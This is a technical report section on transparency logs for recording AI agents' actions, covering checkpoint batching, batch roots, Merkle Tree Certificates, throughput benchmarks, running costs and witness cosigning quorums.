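A log forks when its operator signs two checkpoints that cannot both belong to the same history. This can happen by accident. Suppose an operator starts two copies of Sunlight for the same log, and both begin at 1,000 entries. The first adds ten entries and updates the checkpoint in the database from 1,000 to 1,010. The second collects ten different entries and signs its own checkpoint for 1,010. Its write fails, and the second checkpoint never reaches a reader, because the database no longer holds the checkpoint for 1,000.

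The database also helps if the public storage goes back to an older checkpoint. Amazon advises its storage customers to resend a slow request and cancel the slower copy. Valsorda points out that the cancellation might fail, and the slower copy could then overwrite a newer checkpoint. Restoring an old backup would also bring back an older checkpoint. If Sunlight restarted from that checkpoint, it would give new entries numbers that it had already used, so it starts from the database's copy instead.

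This protects against mistakes but not against a dishonest operator, who controls the database. According to the software's documentation, *sunlight* (2026), anyone who can change the database can make Sunlight sign a split view. Someone who can change only the public storage can at most stop the log. Readers who don't trust the operator still need witnesses.

### Choosing the interval

A submission arrives at a random point in the interval, so on average it waits for half of it:

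```
average wait = batch interval / 2 + time to commit the batch
```

With a one-second interval, Valsorda's average of 700 milliseconds implies that a commit took about 200.

Batching saves work by spreading the signing and writing over many entries. For 2,100 submissions a second, the design document lists eight writes a second to public storage: up to three entry files, three tiles at level 0, one at level 1 and the checkpoint. That count is probably out of date, because it fits tiles of 1,024 hashes, and the document's change log records a switch to the present size, 256, three weeks after the first version. With 256 hashes per tile, 2,100 entries span about nine entry files and nine level 0 tiles, which brings the total to about 20 writes, still only one for every hundred entries.

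The same calculation for other intervals, still at 2,100 submissions a second, gives:

| Batch interval | Entries per checkpoint | Checkpoints signed per second | Public files written per second | Average time in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 105 | 20 | 84 | 25 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 2,100 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 21,000 | 0.1 | 17 | 5 seconds |

Lengthening the checkpoint interval from one second to ten cuts signatures by 90% but removes only about three of the 20 writes per second. At this rate, the entries fill about 16 files a second, which the operator has to write whatever the interval. A short interval mostly adds partial tiles, which the operator can delete later.

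A batch interval of 50 milliseconds is possible only if each commit takes less than 50 milliseconds. If commits took 200 milliseconds, each batch would have to wait for the previous one, and the real interval would be about 200 milliseconds. The example settings in *sunlight* use a 200-millisecond interval and a pool of 750 entries, which limits the log to 3,750 submissions a second. Its documentation advises against intervals longer than one second.

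For agents, the waiting matters more than the writes. A coding agent in the Copilot data took about 5.5 seconds per step. If it waited for the log at every step, an average wait of 0.7 seconds would add 13% to its running time, and 5.2 seconds would nearly double it. A longer interval also lengthens the compromise window and leaves more entries in memory when a server crashes. An interval of a second or less therefore seems right for most agent logs. A longer one makes sense only where signing is slow, for instance because the key is in specially protected hardware.

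### Waiting for inclusion or accepting a promise

An agent log could instead immediately return a signed promise to include each entry, as the first certificate logs did. It could then sign a checkpoint every ten seconds without slowing any agent, and could keep accepting entries during a short storage failure.

But using promises would also bring back the merge deadline. Suppose the supplier's agent ships the parts as soon as it has a promise, and the log's server then loses the entry. After the deadline, anyone who still has the promise can prove that the log's operator broke it, but an auditor who reads the log won't find the order. Benjamin (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, calls a single missed deadline a disaster for certificates, because it leaves a valid certificate in use that no monitor can see.

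If the supplier waits for inclusion before shipping, it receives no receipt for a lost entry and can send the entry again. A slow merge delays the shipment but leaves no gap in the log. Benjamin argues that this replaces a requirement for perfection with an ordinary engineering decision about how much delay and downtime to accept.

Promises also need one signature per entry, which reduces the savings from batching. Sunlight still signs a promise for each entry because it has to produce receipts in the format that browsers already accept. Valsorda says that signing these receipts and verifying certificates take up most of Sunlight's processor time. An agent log can instead return an inclusion proof and the signed checkpoint, as Rekor does, so that one signature covers the whole batch.

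If agents wait for the log, an outage can stop them too. Valsorda's target for Sunlight is 99.5% availability, which allows 50 minutes of downtime a week. After the announcement, Ben Laurie, one of the designers of the original certificate logs, called the single server the weak point. Valsorda replied that certificate authorities can submit to another log, and that systems spread over several servers have fewer short outages but perhaps more long ones. In the later discussion that Benjamin opened, Laurie proposed using several cheap, unreliable logs, only some of which have to accept each entry.

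An agent operator could also queue digests during an outage. At 10,000 calls a second, 50 minutes of downtime produces 30 million digests, or just under 1 GB. The queue is easy to store, but the operator controls it, so the compromise window for the earliest calls grows to 50 minutes. A reasonable policy is to let agents continue reading and searching while the queue builds up, but hold back payments and deletions until the log has included them.

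### Submitting only a batch root

Changing the interval between checkpoints does not reduce the number of full tiles. A shared log that took a million entries a second would write about 7,800 full tiles and entry files every second. Two-level batching keeps most entries out of the shared log. Each operator builds a Merkle tree over its own batch of events and submits only the root, called the batch root, as a single entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this with a blockchain in place of the shared log.

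With 10,000 events in each batch, a million calls a second become 100 entries a second, and the shared log takes 116 days to reach a billion. To prove that one event is in such a log, the operator supplies the event, its salt and two inclusion proofs:

```
event to batch root (10,000 events)              up to 14 hashes
batch root to shared root (1 billion entries)    up to 30 hashes
total                                            up to 44 hashes = 1,408 bytes
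```

The reader hashes the salted event and combines the result with the first 14 hashes to get the batch root. The reader then hashes the shared log entry containing this root, combines that hash with the other 30 and compares the result with the root in a checkpoint. A single log of all 10 trillion events would also need up to 44 hashes, so the second level doesn't make the proof longer.

Batching events before submitting them to the shared log adds delay. If both levels use a one-second interval, an event waits on average half a second for its batch to close and then about 0.7 seconds for the shared log, plus the time the operator needs to build and save the batch. Smaller firms have to close their batches on a timer instead of waiting for 10,000 events. If every operator submits one root a second, 10,000 operators add 10,000 entries a second to the shared log, regardless of how many calls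 their agents make.

The operator must also keep the hashes of the events in each batch, about 320 KB for 10,000 events. Without these hashes, nobody can connect an event to its root, even if the event survives. The supplier can reduce this risk by sending the manufacturer the 14 hashes for their order (448 bytes) as soon as the batch closes.

### What happens if an operator submits two roots

Suppose the supplier wants to show the manufacturer an order for 1,000 parts and an auditor an order for 10,000. It builds two versions of its batch 5,001 and submits both roots. Each reader receives a valid proof of up to 44 hashes. But both roots are now entries in the shared log, and the log's operator can't remove either without failing the next consistency proof. If the supplier submits only one root, one of the readers gets no valid proof.

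For the two roots to count as evidence, each entry should contain the operator's name, the batch number and the operator's signature. Otherwise the supplier could claim that the roots cover different periods, or that a competitor had submitted one of them. An honest operator that crashes may submit the same root twice, which does no harm. But it should save the batch before submitting the root, so it can't build a different batch under the same number after a restart.

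A proof of the first root does not reveal the second to either reader, so somebody has to read the log and look for repeated batch numbers. One monitor can do this for every operator, because 100 entries a second at about 200 bytes each is only 1.7 GB a day. The supplier could also send the two roots to two different shared logs, so its partners need to know in advance which log it uses.

A supplier can also put both versions of the order into one batch, at different positions, and show each reader only one. This is harder to detect because both versions are under a single root, so the monitor has no conflicting roots to find. An auditor who can open the whole batch would see both versions. Without such an auditor, the best protection is a copy that the supplier doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's own log of the call or its signed request.

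### Merkle Tree Certificates

Certificate authorities are preparing to batch-sign website certificates. Today, an authority signs each certificate before it goes into the public logs. In the IETF draft for Merkle Tree Certificates, the authority instead adds the certificate's details to its own log and then signs the log. The website's certificate consists of those details, an inclusion proof, and signatures from the authority and outside cosigners.

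The reason for the change is signature size. Quantum computers may eventually be able to forge today's signatures, which can be as small as 64 bytes. ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller replacements, needs 2,420 bytes. A certificate with one signature from the authority and two from logs would carry 7,260 bytes of signatures. Let's Encrypt estimates that a full connection set-up with such signatures would take well over 10 KB, and Cloudflare found that a meaningful share of connections fail at that size.

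To keep the proofs short, the authority signs parts of the tree as well as the whole. Suppose the last checkpoint covered entries 0 to 4 and the authority has since added entries 5 to 12. It signs a new checkpoint for all 13 entries, then signs two subtrees, one with entries 4 to 7 and the other with entries 8 to 12. A proof for entry 10 only has to reach the top of the second subtree, which takes three hashes instead of four. Two subtrees are always enough to cover the new entries efficiently.

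Batching saves much more in a large log. The IETF draft gives the example of an authority the size of Let's Encrypt that issues week-long certificates and signs a checkpoint every two seconds. Each batch has about 2,500 certificates, so a proof needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, however many certificates the log already holds. The authority produces three signatures for the batch instead of 2,500.

A shared log of agents' batch roots could use the same method. At 100 roots a second, a signed subtree covering the latest second's roots would shorten the upper part of the proof from 30 hashes to about seven, but witnesses would have to sign the subtrees too.

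The draft describes the same trade-off between delay and signing work but doesn't set a batch interval. It recommends that an authority finish one round of signing before starting the next, and that each round cover every entry added since the previous one. Batches then grow automatically when cosigners are slow. An authority is responsible for every entry in a subtree it signs, so it has to check them all before signing.

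Browsers can avoid the signatures for slightly older certificates. About once an hour, the authority marks the current size of its log as a landmark, and browsers download the hashes of the subtrees that cover the new entries. A website can then send a proof of 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, with no signature. Each browser stores about 11 KB of hashes per authority. Websites still need the signed version for new certificates and for browsers that haven't updated.

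The draft, unlike Sunlight's design document, includes a plan for forks. An authority that loses part of its records might sign two inconsistent versions of its log. Cosigners that have accepted one version can't sign the other, so the log may never again get enough cosignatures. The draft therefore gives each authority a numbered series of logs and lets it move to the next one after such a failure, with browser makers treating the move as an incident. Operators of agent logs need a similar plan, because agents that wait for inclusion can't continue without a working log.

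In late 2026, the design was close to deployment but not yet a standard. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists version 08, dated 1 November, as a working-group draft. Let's Encrypt planned to open a test service in late 2026 and to be ready for production in 2027. McPherrin says in *How Let's Encrypt is deploying Merkle Tree Certificates* that the organisation has already added the new certificates to its issuing software. Newsroom America reported in November that Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency was putting over €1 million into this work.

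Cloudflare is setting up its own certificate authority, which it introduced in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). Zorz's *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) reports that the company has applied to four of the programmes that decide which authorities browsers and operating systems trust. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

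Cloudflare and Chrome have also been testing the design on real internet traffic. According to Transparency.dev, an ordinary certificate backs each new one, and the test uses only the version without signatures. The test therefore involves no outside witnesses and can't measure how long an authority would have to wait for their cosignatures.

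## Measured throughput and running cost

A single server running tiled-log software can add thousands of entries a second. The fastest tests exceeded the platform workload's rate of 10,000 a second, but the published tests at that speed lasted only minutes and used logs of a few million entries.

### Tests of general-purpose logs

Tessera is Google's software library for building tiled logs of any kind. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports that it can handle over 10,000 entries a second on a local file system and 5,000 on Google Cloud. *Tessera Storage Performance*, from transparency.dev, describes tests on several kinds of machine, including a very small one that Google offers for free.

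| Machine | Storage | Entries per second | Average time until an entry is in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine, using up to 7 cores | Mirrored fast solid-state drives | 10,000 | 3.1 seconds |
| Virtual machine with 12 cores | Two mirrored hard disks | 1,600 | 3.2 seconds |
| The same, without a check for duplicates | Two mirrored hard disks | 2,900 | 6.0 seconds |
| Free virtual machine | Network disk | 1,500 | 1.2 seconds |
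| Free virtual machine | Separate MySQL database service | 2,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| Free virtual machine | MySQL on the same machine | 300 | 1.1 seconds |
| Two Google Cloud servers | Google's cloud storage and 30% of one database server | 5,000 | Not published |

The rates with a published delay are averages over 30 seconds. The log in the fastest test held 5 million entries, about eight minutes' worth at that speed.

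Checking for duplicates cut throughput by almost half on hard disks, and from 3,000 entries a second to 800 in the smallest Google Cloud set-up. An agent log needs to remember only recent submissions, so it could avoid much of this slowdown.

IPng Networks, a small Swiss network company, ran the most detailed independent tests. *Certificate Transparency - Part 1 - TesseraCT* (2025) tested TesseraCT, Google's certificate log built on Tessera, on an old Dell R630 with 20 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. *Certificate Transparency - Part 2 - Sunlight* (2025) repeated the tests with Sunlight on the same machine.

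| Software | Storage | Batch or checkpoint interval | Submissions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesseraCT | Local solid-state drives | 2 seconds | 12,000 at the peak |
| TesseraCT | Object storage and a MariaDB database | 5 seconds | 400 for a few hours, with errors at 1,000 |
| Sunlight | Local solid-state drives | 0.2 seconds | About 4,400 new entries, over three minutes |
| Sunlight | Object storage | 0.2 seconds | 1,000 reliably, 4,200 with some errors |

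At its peak, TesseraCT used 18.5 of the 20 cores, while the drives had spare capacity. IPng's published counts for this peak cover only 12 seconds. IPng considered 8,000 writes a second safe if the same machine also answered 4,000 read requests a second.

Sunlight left much of the processor idle, so the processor was not its bottleneck. In the slowest 1% of batches, updating the table of known certificates took at least 0.84 seconds, while the whole batch took at least 1.1 seconds. Here too, checking for duplicates seems to have taken most of the time.

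IPng also varied Sunlight's batch interval. Sunlight added 6,440 entries a second with a 0.1-second interval, 4,400 with 0.2 seconds and 4,855 with 2 seconds. These results don't isolate the effect of the interval, because the log already held about 8 million entries in the 0.2-second test and fewer than 2 million in the other two.

Real certificate traffic is much lighter. IPng estimates that authorities issue about 17 million certificates a day worldwide, or 200 a second. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports that existing logs receive roughly 300 submissions a second. Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* puts the largest six-month certificate log so far at 1.93 billion entries. An agent log taking 10,000 entries a second would pass that size in 54 hours. The tests therefore show that the software is fast enough, but not that a log can run at this speed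 for months.

### PunkGo, a log built for agents

PunkGo, the logging system in *Right to History*, is much slower. It recorded 390 to 450 actions a second in five-second tests on a desktop computer with a 20-core processor, 64 GB of memory and a fast solid-state drive. The median delay was under 1.3 milliseconds. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, as in any Merkle tree of that size.

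PunkGo is slower mainly because it handles one action at a time. For each action, it checks the agent's permissions and budget, writes the event to storage, updates the tree and produces a checkpoint. Tessera and Sunlight spread the storage and signing work over a batch.

PunkGo also loads every hash in the tree each time it adds an entry, so it slows down as the log grows. Producing a proof, which involves the same loading, took 1.4 milliseconds at 1,000 entries and 19 milliseconds at 10,000. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical. If adding an entry to a log of 10,000 also took 19 milliseconds, the rate would fall to about 50 a second. The figure of 400 a second therefore applies to a nearly empty log, because PunkGo would reach 10,000 entries after 25 seconds at that rate.

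Sunlight avoids this second problem by keeping only the right-hand edge of the tree in memory. With the same fix, PunkGo would still write to storage for each action, but writing each action separately gives an agent its receipt in about a millisecond instead of making it wait up to several seconds for a batch. The paper's estimate for a personal agent is at most a few thousand actions a day, which PunkGo is fast enough to handle. A larger operator could keep a local log of this kind and submit batch roots to a faster shared one.

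### What the benchmarks leave out

In June 2025, *CT server benchmarks* (Barre, 2025) compared Barre's own log software, CompactLog, with Sunlight and Cloudflare's Azul. Barre sent each certificates for 60 seconds at three levels of load and found large differences in speed and delay.

Ayer replied that the delays mostly came from the settings. Sunlight consistently took 1,000 milliseconds, its default batch interval, and Barre confirmed that CompactLog had used a 50-millisecond interval. Barre defended the comparison, arguing that there is no reason to make a log wait a full second if it can safely run at 50 milliseconds.

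Ayer's more serious objection was that CompactLog issued receipts before the entries were safely on disk. He forced a test machine to restart right after receiving a receipt, and found that the entry was gone and the log would not start again. Barre answered that local storage was meant for testing and that real deployments would use cloud storage, which itself protects the data. But a benchmark on local storage still compares CompactLog, which doesn't wait for entries to reach the disk, with software that does.

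Ayer also filled the disk, and CompactLog stopped answering read requests. Sunlight's files remain readable when writing fails. He advised operators to choose reliable software and divide writes among several logs rather than look for the fastest software. This advice also makes sense for agent logs, because a log that loses entries after issuing receipts is useless as evidence, however fast it is.

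In the discussion under *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (Valsorda, 2025), David Cook described testing Sunlight's local storage with a tool that reconstructs the states in which a crash could leave the files. He checked whether the log recovered from each state. He reported problems only for file systems that can leave a file half renamed, and many file systems are designed to prevent this.

Barre's later count of storage requests is more useful than his speed test. For a million certificates, CompactLog made 12,847 writes to storage and Sunlight made 287,364. A million entries fill only about 7,800 tiles and entry files, so most of Sunlight's writes must have been partial tiles, checkpoints and other small updates. The number of these small writes depends on the batch interval, which Barre did not give for this count.

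### What it costs to run a certificate log

Valsorda estimated in Sunlight's design document that running the write side of a log would cost $4,000 a year at the certificate traffic of the time, about 70 submissions a second. The estimate excludes the cost of serving readers.

Tuscolo, a public certificate log that Valsorda's company Geomys runs with Sunlight, costs about $10,350 a year. The server cost £5,250, or roughly $2,300 a year over three years. The other $8,000 a year pays for space in a data centre, support and 500 megabits per second of outgoing bandwidth.

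The log uses only a small part of that server. *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* (Valsorda, 2026) reported that the log needed two processor cores and 300 MB of memory. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) showed 381.5 million entries in June, occupying 312 GiB on disk, or about 880 bytes each. The log was adding 1.9 million entries a day, an average of 22 a second.

Its outgoing traffic, however, was 400 to 800 megabits per second. At 600, readers download about 6.5 TB a day, as much as 19 complete copies of the log. This traffic would make the same log much more expensive in the cloud. The prices below are assumptions close to what large cloud providers have charged in recent years:

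```
storage             $0.023 per GB per month
write requests      $5 per million
computing           $0.04 per core per hour
outgoing traffic    $0.05 per GB
```

| Resource | Tuscolo's approximate use | Yearly cost at these prices |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 335 GB (312 GiB) | $90 |
| Write requests | 8 a second (estimated) | $1,300 |
| Computing | 2 cores | $700 |
| Outgoing traffic | 600 megabits per second | $118,000 |

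Bandwidth is by far the largest running cost, though it is much cheaper when it comes with rented space in a data centre. It may also explain part of the Let's Encrypt bill. MerkleMap doubted that bill, arguing that it would mean sending out the whole dataset hundreds of times, but Tuscolo's readers download the equivalent of about 7,000 copies a year. Valsorda puts the traffic of old-style logs at 1 to 2 gigabits per second, which would cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year at the assumed price.

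### How long the law requires logs to last

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period that is useful for estimating log storage. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such systems.

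These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date that *Right to History* still gives, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent outside these categories has no six-month duty under these articles.

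### The cost of a billion agent entries

The table shows the cost of keeping a billion entries for six months at the same assumed prices. It assumes a log that takes 10,000 entries a second, batches them every second and has ten readers, each of whom downloads everything once. It bases the computing cost on the seven cores in Tessera's fastest test. The payload store holds events and salts, with a thousand events in each file.

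| Cost | Full events in the log | Records with digests | Bare digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the log, including tree hashes | 8.03 TB | 532 GB | 64 GB |
| Six months' storage | $1,110 | $73 | $9 |
| Write requests | $41 | $41 | $41 |
| Computing | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Ten complete downloads | $4,020 | $266 | $32 |
| Payload store for six months | None | $1,110 | $1,110 |
| Total | $5,180 | $1,500 | $1,200 |

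Digests save money only by making downloads smaller, because the operator still pays to store the events. At these prices, three complete downloads cost more than six months' storage, regardless of entry size. If the operator keeps everything for 12 months, as Birkholz and colleagues recommend, the storage cost doubles and the other costs stay the same.

The number of write requests depends on how the operator groups entries and events. A log that takes 100 entries a second and batches them every second needs about 42 million writes per billion entries, five times as many, because it publishes so many partial tiles. Those writes cost about $210. Sunlight's writes would cost over $1,400 at the rate in Barre's test.

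Saving each event as its own file in the payload store would be worse, because a billion writes cost $5,000, more than four times the cost of storage. Events can share a file and still have separate access controls if the operator encrypts each one with its own key.

A platform making 10,000 calls a second produces about 315 billion entries a year. Logging only digests would cost roughly $380,000 a year, including $350,000 for the payload store. Logging full events would cost about $1.6 million a year. These estimates leave out compression and staff.

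The digest log alone could run on a server like Tuscolo's. Six months of digests and tree hashes take up 10 TB, and Tuscolo's drives can hold about 15 TB with enough redundancy to survive two drive failures. Ten readers keeping up with new entries would together need about 50 megabits per second, a tenth of the bandwidth in Tuscolo's contract. With full events, even one reader would need 640 megabits per second, more than the contract includes.

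### Growing beyond one log

Certificate logs are already split into shards, each with its own tree and key. *Certificate Transparency - Part 3 - Operations* (2025) describes how IPng set up five shards per log, each for certificates that expire in a particular half-year. The operator can close a shard once its certificates have expired, and later delete it. Sunlight can run all the shards in one program, while TesseraCT uses a separate program for each, so a malformed submission that crashes one leaves the others running.

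Splitting a log by time limits its size but adds little write capacity. In June 2026, one of Tuscolo's four shards received 93% of the new entries. Agent actions have no expiry date, so if an operator split the log by the date of each action, all new entries would go to the current shard.

A shard's length also affects storage costs, because the operator can't remove single entries from a tree. If a shard covers six months and every entry must last at least six months, the first entry has to stay for a year and the average entry for nine months. With monthly shards, the average is six and a half months.

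To take a million entries a second without first combining them into batch roots, operators would need about a hundred logs running at 10,000 each. They could assign entries to logs in two main ways:

| | One log per operator | Logs by trace |
|---|---|---|
| How an entry gets its log | By the company that submits it | By a hash of the trace's identifier |
| What stays together | Everything one company logged | Both companies' entries for one task |
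| Spread of the load | Uneven, and a very large operator may need several logs | Even, unless a single task is enormous |
| Main difficulty | The two sides of an inter-agent call are in different logs | Anyone looking for all of a company's actions has to search every log |

Either way, as with batch roots, readers need to know in advance which log an entry belongs to.

Splitting the log also removes the single order across all entries. Suppose the manufacturer withdraws its agent's permission to buy parts, and the agent places an order at almost the same moment. If the withdrawal is entry 5,000 in one log and the order is entry 9,000 in another, the entry numbers don't show which came first. Neither do the timestamps, because each company sets its own clock. PunkGo avoids the problem by sending every action through one process. *Right to History* notes that multiple processes would have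 to agree on the order, and leaves this to future work.

Agents rarely need a complete ordering of their actions, because related actions can refer to one another. If the supplier's entry contains the digest of the manufacturer's signed request, the request must have existed before the entry. This works across any number of logs.

For unrelated actions, the logs can include one another's checkpoints. If the supplier's log has an entry containing the manufacturer's latest checkpoint, everything under that checkpoint existed before the supplier made the entry. If the checkpoint covers the withdrawal, the supplier's later batches must have closed after the withdrawal. This shows when the log committed to the order, but the agent may have placed the order earlier.

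If logs exchange checkpoints every second, the order of entries in different logs is uncertain to within about a second unless the entries refer to one another. At a million calls a second, that leaves roughly a million entries whose order nobody can prove. A company that needs to know whether a payment was made before permission was withdrawn should therefore have one service handle both events and record them in the same log.

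## Getting each checkpoint cosigned by independent witnesses

The log's operator can sign a checkpoint every second and still sign a conflicting one for somebody else. Cosignatures from independent witnesses prevent this, but the log's server has to collect them for every checkpoint, which adds delay and gives the witnesses work.

### One request and one reply

C2SP's specification for witnesses, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, reduces cosigning to a single exchange. The log's server sends the witness the log's size at their last exchange, the new checkpoint and a consistency proof between the two. In the specification's example, the log has grown from 20,852,014 entries to 20,852,163. The witness then takes these steps:

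1. It looks up the log by name and rejects the request if it doesn't know the log.
2. It checks the log's signature on the checkpoint.
3. It compares the old size in the request with the size it last cosigned.
4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, it checks that the root hash is still the same.
5. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
6. It returns its cosignature, which includes the time of signing.

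If the sizes in step 3 differ, the witness replies with a conflict and the size it has on record. The log's server can then build a proof from that size and try again. The mismatch can be innocent, for example when a reply gets lost after the witness has saved the checkpoint. A failed proof in step 4 is more serious, and the witness must refuse to sign. It may keep the request, because the log's signature makes it possible evidence of misconduct.

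The witness has to do steps 3 and 5 as one indivisible operation. Suppose it last signed at 1,000 entries and receives two requests at once, for 1,010 and 1,020. If it checked both against 1,000, it could save 1,020 and then overwrite that with 1,010. Its saved size would then be 1,010 even though it had signed for 1,020, so a dishonest operator could replace the last ten entries and get a second version signed.

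The signing time in each cosignature protects against a log that hides recent entries by serving an old checkpoint, whose signatures are all still valid. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a public directory of encryption keys backed by a log. The first version didn't check for old checkpoints, and Valsorda suggests using the cosignature times to add this check. In an agent log, these times also show that the entries existed by a certain moment, regardless of the operator's clock.

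The log's server can put the cosignatures into the receipt with the inclusion proof, so a reader can verify everything offline. The specification now recommends ML-DSA-44 signatures, which are 2,420 bytes each. Three of them are almost as large as a typical 8 KB event. At 10,000 calls a second, saving all three with every event would add 6.3 TB a day, while saving one copy for each one-second batch would add about 630 MB.

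### What a witness can see

Because a witness never reads entries, it can serve logs of almost any kind. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out that the witness of a firmware log can't determine whether the firmware is legitimate. Valsorda argues that witnesses are also cheap enough to run as a free public service.

Witnessing also suits companies that want to keep their agents' records private, because a witness receives only the log's name, size and root hash. However, Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that publishes the latest size of every log it serves. If a company used it for a log of individual calls, a competitor could subtract yesterday's size from today's to learn how many calls the company's agents had logged. The company can avoid this by submitting batch roots to a shared log instead.

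### How many cosignatures are enough

An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, but a dishonest one can sign both. Suppose readers require q cosignatures from a set of n witnesses. A split view needs 2q cosignatures in total, and n honest witnesses would supply at most n. The rest have to come from witnesses that sign twice:

```
dishonest witnesses needed for a split view = 2q − n
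(none, if the result is zero or less)
```

Requiring a larger quorum makes cheating harder, but it also makes it more likely that offline witnesses will hold up a checkpoint. The last column below assumes that each witness is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses needed | Time without a quorum per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 3 minutes |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 5 hours |
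| 3 of 10 | 0 | Under a second |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | Under a second |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | About a second |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | About a minute |

Requiring cosignatures from seven of ten witnesses looks like a good choice for an agent log, as long as the ten are independent. A shared cloud provider or software bug could take several offline at once.

Valsorda's keyserver requires each checkpoint to be cosigned by two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, which also runs the keyserver. Geomys could in principle have its own witness sign two conflicting histories, send one to TrustFabric and the other to Mullvad, and reach a quorum for both. This matters little in a demonstration, but readers of an agent log shouldn't count a witness run by the log's operator toward the quorum.

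The table also shows that requiring cosignatures from any three of the ten witnesses gives no protection if every reader uses that threshold. The operator could send one history to three honest witnesses and another to three others, and none of them would notice. Valsorda notes that when readers accept three cosignatures, monitors need at least eight. Any group of eight shares at least one witness with any group of three, and if that witness is honest, the monitor and the other readers see the same history.

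A log could use this to answer agents quickly, by releasing receipts after three cosignatures and collecting the others in the background for monitors and auditors. However, the witness protocol doesn't yet define how monitors should obtain the larger set. According to its section on this, which is still marked as unfinished, some logs may be unable to collect the extra cosignatures themselves.

Counting machines can also overstate the number of independent witnesses. TrustFabric has placed 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers built only for witnessing, with custodians around the world. This makes the team harder to coerce, but Transparency.dev says that all 15 depend on TrustFabric's reputation, so a cautious reader would count them as one witness. The policy format that Valsorda uses can handle this by requiring signatures from, for example, three of ten operators and accepting a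 signature from any of an operator's machines.

### The 2024 exchange about busy logs

Today's designs for busy logs go back to a discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, a public log for signatures. In *Witnessing for high-traffic log* (2024), Hayden Blauzvern of Sigstore explained that Sigstore's log didn't batch its entries and produced new checkpoints so often that two witnesses were very unlikely to see the same one. Cosignatures on different checkpoints can't form a quorum. As a workaround, Sigstore published a "stable" checkpoint every five minutes for witnesses to sign.

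Five minutes was too long for people waiting to sign software. Blauzvern thought even a one-minute batch would be unpleasant, but one second would be acceptable. A delay of about ten seconds would break existing software, because its timeouts were probably shorter than that.

Rasmus Dahlberg of Sigsum replied that his project had faced the same problem. In its first protocol, the log left each checkpoint available for some time for witnesses to collect. This was slow, and it excluded logs that outsiders couldn't reach over the internet. Sigsum therefore changed the protocol so that the log contacts the witnesses. With this design, a company could run an agent log behind its firewall and still get its checkpoints cosigned.

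Dahlberg described two ways to organise the cosigning rounds. Sigsum planned to pick a checkpoint every 5 to 10 seconds, collect as many cosignatures as it could, then publish the result. A working witness should answer within that time, so waiting longer would add few cosignatures. For a log that had to keep the delay to about a second, he suggested publishing as soon as the minimum number of witnesses had signed, for example three of ten, and starting the next round immediately.

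Blauzvern worried that the log and its witnesses would get out of sync, because a witness might have saved a checkpoint even if the request timed out. Valsorda, who wanted cosignatures for the Go checksum database, replied that the log should assume the witness still has its old state and leave the witness out for a round or so. If that assumption is wrong, the witness's next reply will be a conflict that includes the correct size, and the witness can rejoin in the following round.

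Valsorda was also more optimistic about speed, and thought that the whole process could fit into one second:

```
collect a batch of entries                        500 ms
get a quorum of cosignatures                      500 ms
    round trip, US west coast to Europe           under 150 ms
    left for the witness to check, save and sign  350 ms
```

The log would contact all witnesses at the same time over connections it kept open. The delay then depends on the slowest witness needed for the quorum, and an offline witness doesn't hold up the others.

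### What Rekor did next

Sigstore adopted batching in Rekor v2, the tiled version of its log. Sigstore says it makes users wait a few seconds because batching allows more requests per second and makes witnessing possible. Before the launch, Sigstore told developers to expect a new checkpoint about every two seconds and said that cosignatures might later add a few seconds. Sigstore's *Releases* lists witnessing as enabled in version 2.0.1, published on 10 November 2025, a month after version 2.0.0.

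Sigstore had planned to make Rekor v2 the default for everyone, but it now says its public service will keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future. Version 2 runs in production for projects that choose it. Sigstore would rather not disrupt its users twice, since v2 requires changes to their software and the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures will too. It doesn't list the delay from batching and witnessing among its reasons.

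Certificate logs are adding witnesses too. Transparency.dev's *Releases* reports that TesseraCT can now publish cosigned checkpoints and has a setting for how long to wait for witnesses.

### How long cosigning takes

The best public measurements come from the Geomys test witness, which publishes its counters. In the 21.5 hours up to 2 November 2026, it received 496,934 requests, or 6.4 a second, and answered 401,932 of them with a cosignature. It handled requests in 5.4 milliseconds on average, with a 99th percentile of 13 milliseconds, whereas Valsorda had allowed 350 milliseconds.

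These times exclude network travel, which would account for most of the delay. With a round trip of 150 milliseconds, a log would get this witness's response in about 165 milliseconds. This is consistent with Valsorda's statement that cosigning added less than a second to each update of his keyserver, though he gives no detailed measurements.

The counters also show how often each log came back for another cosignature.

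| Log | Entries in the log | Cosignatures in 21.5 hours | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Coach and Horses 2026h2 (test log) | 4.66 billion | 26,133 | 3.0 seconds |
| Google's Plumbers Arms 2026h2 | 1.63 billion | 50,333 | 1.5 seconds |
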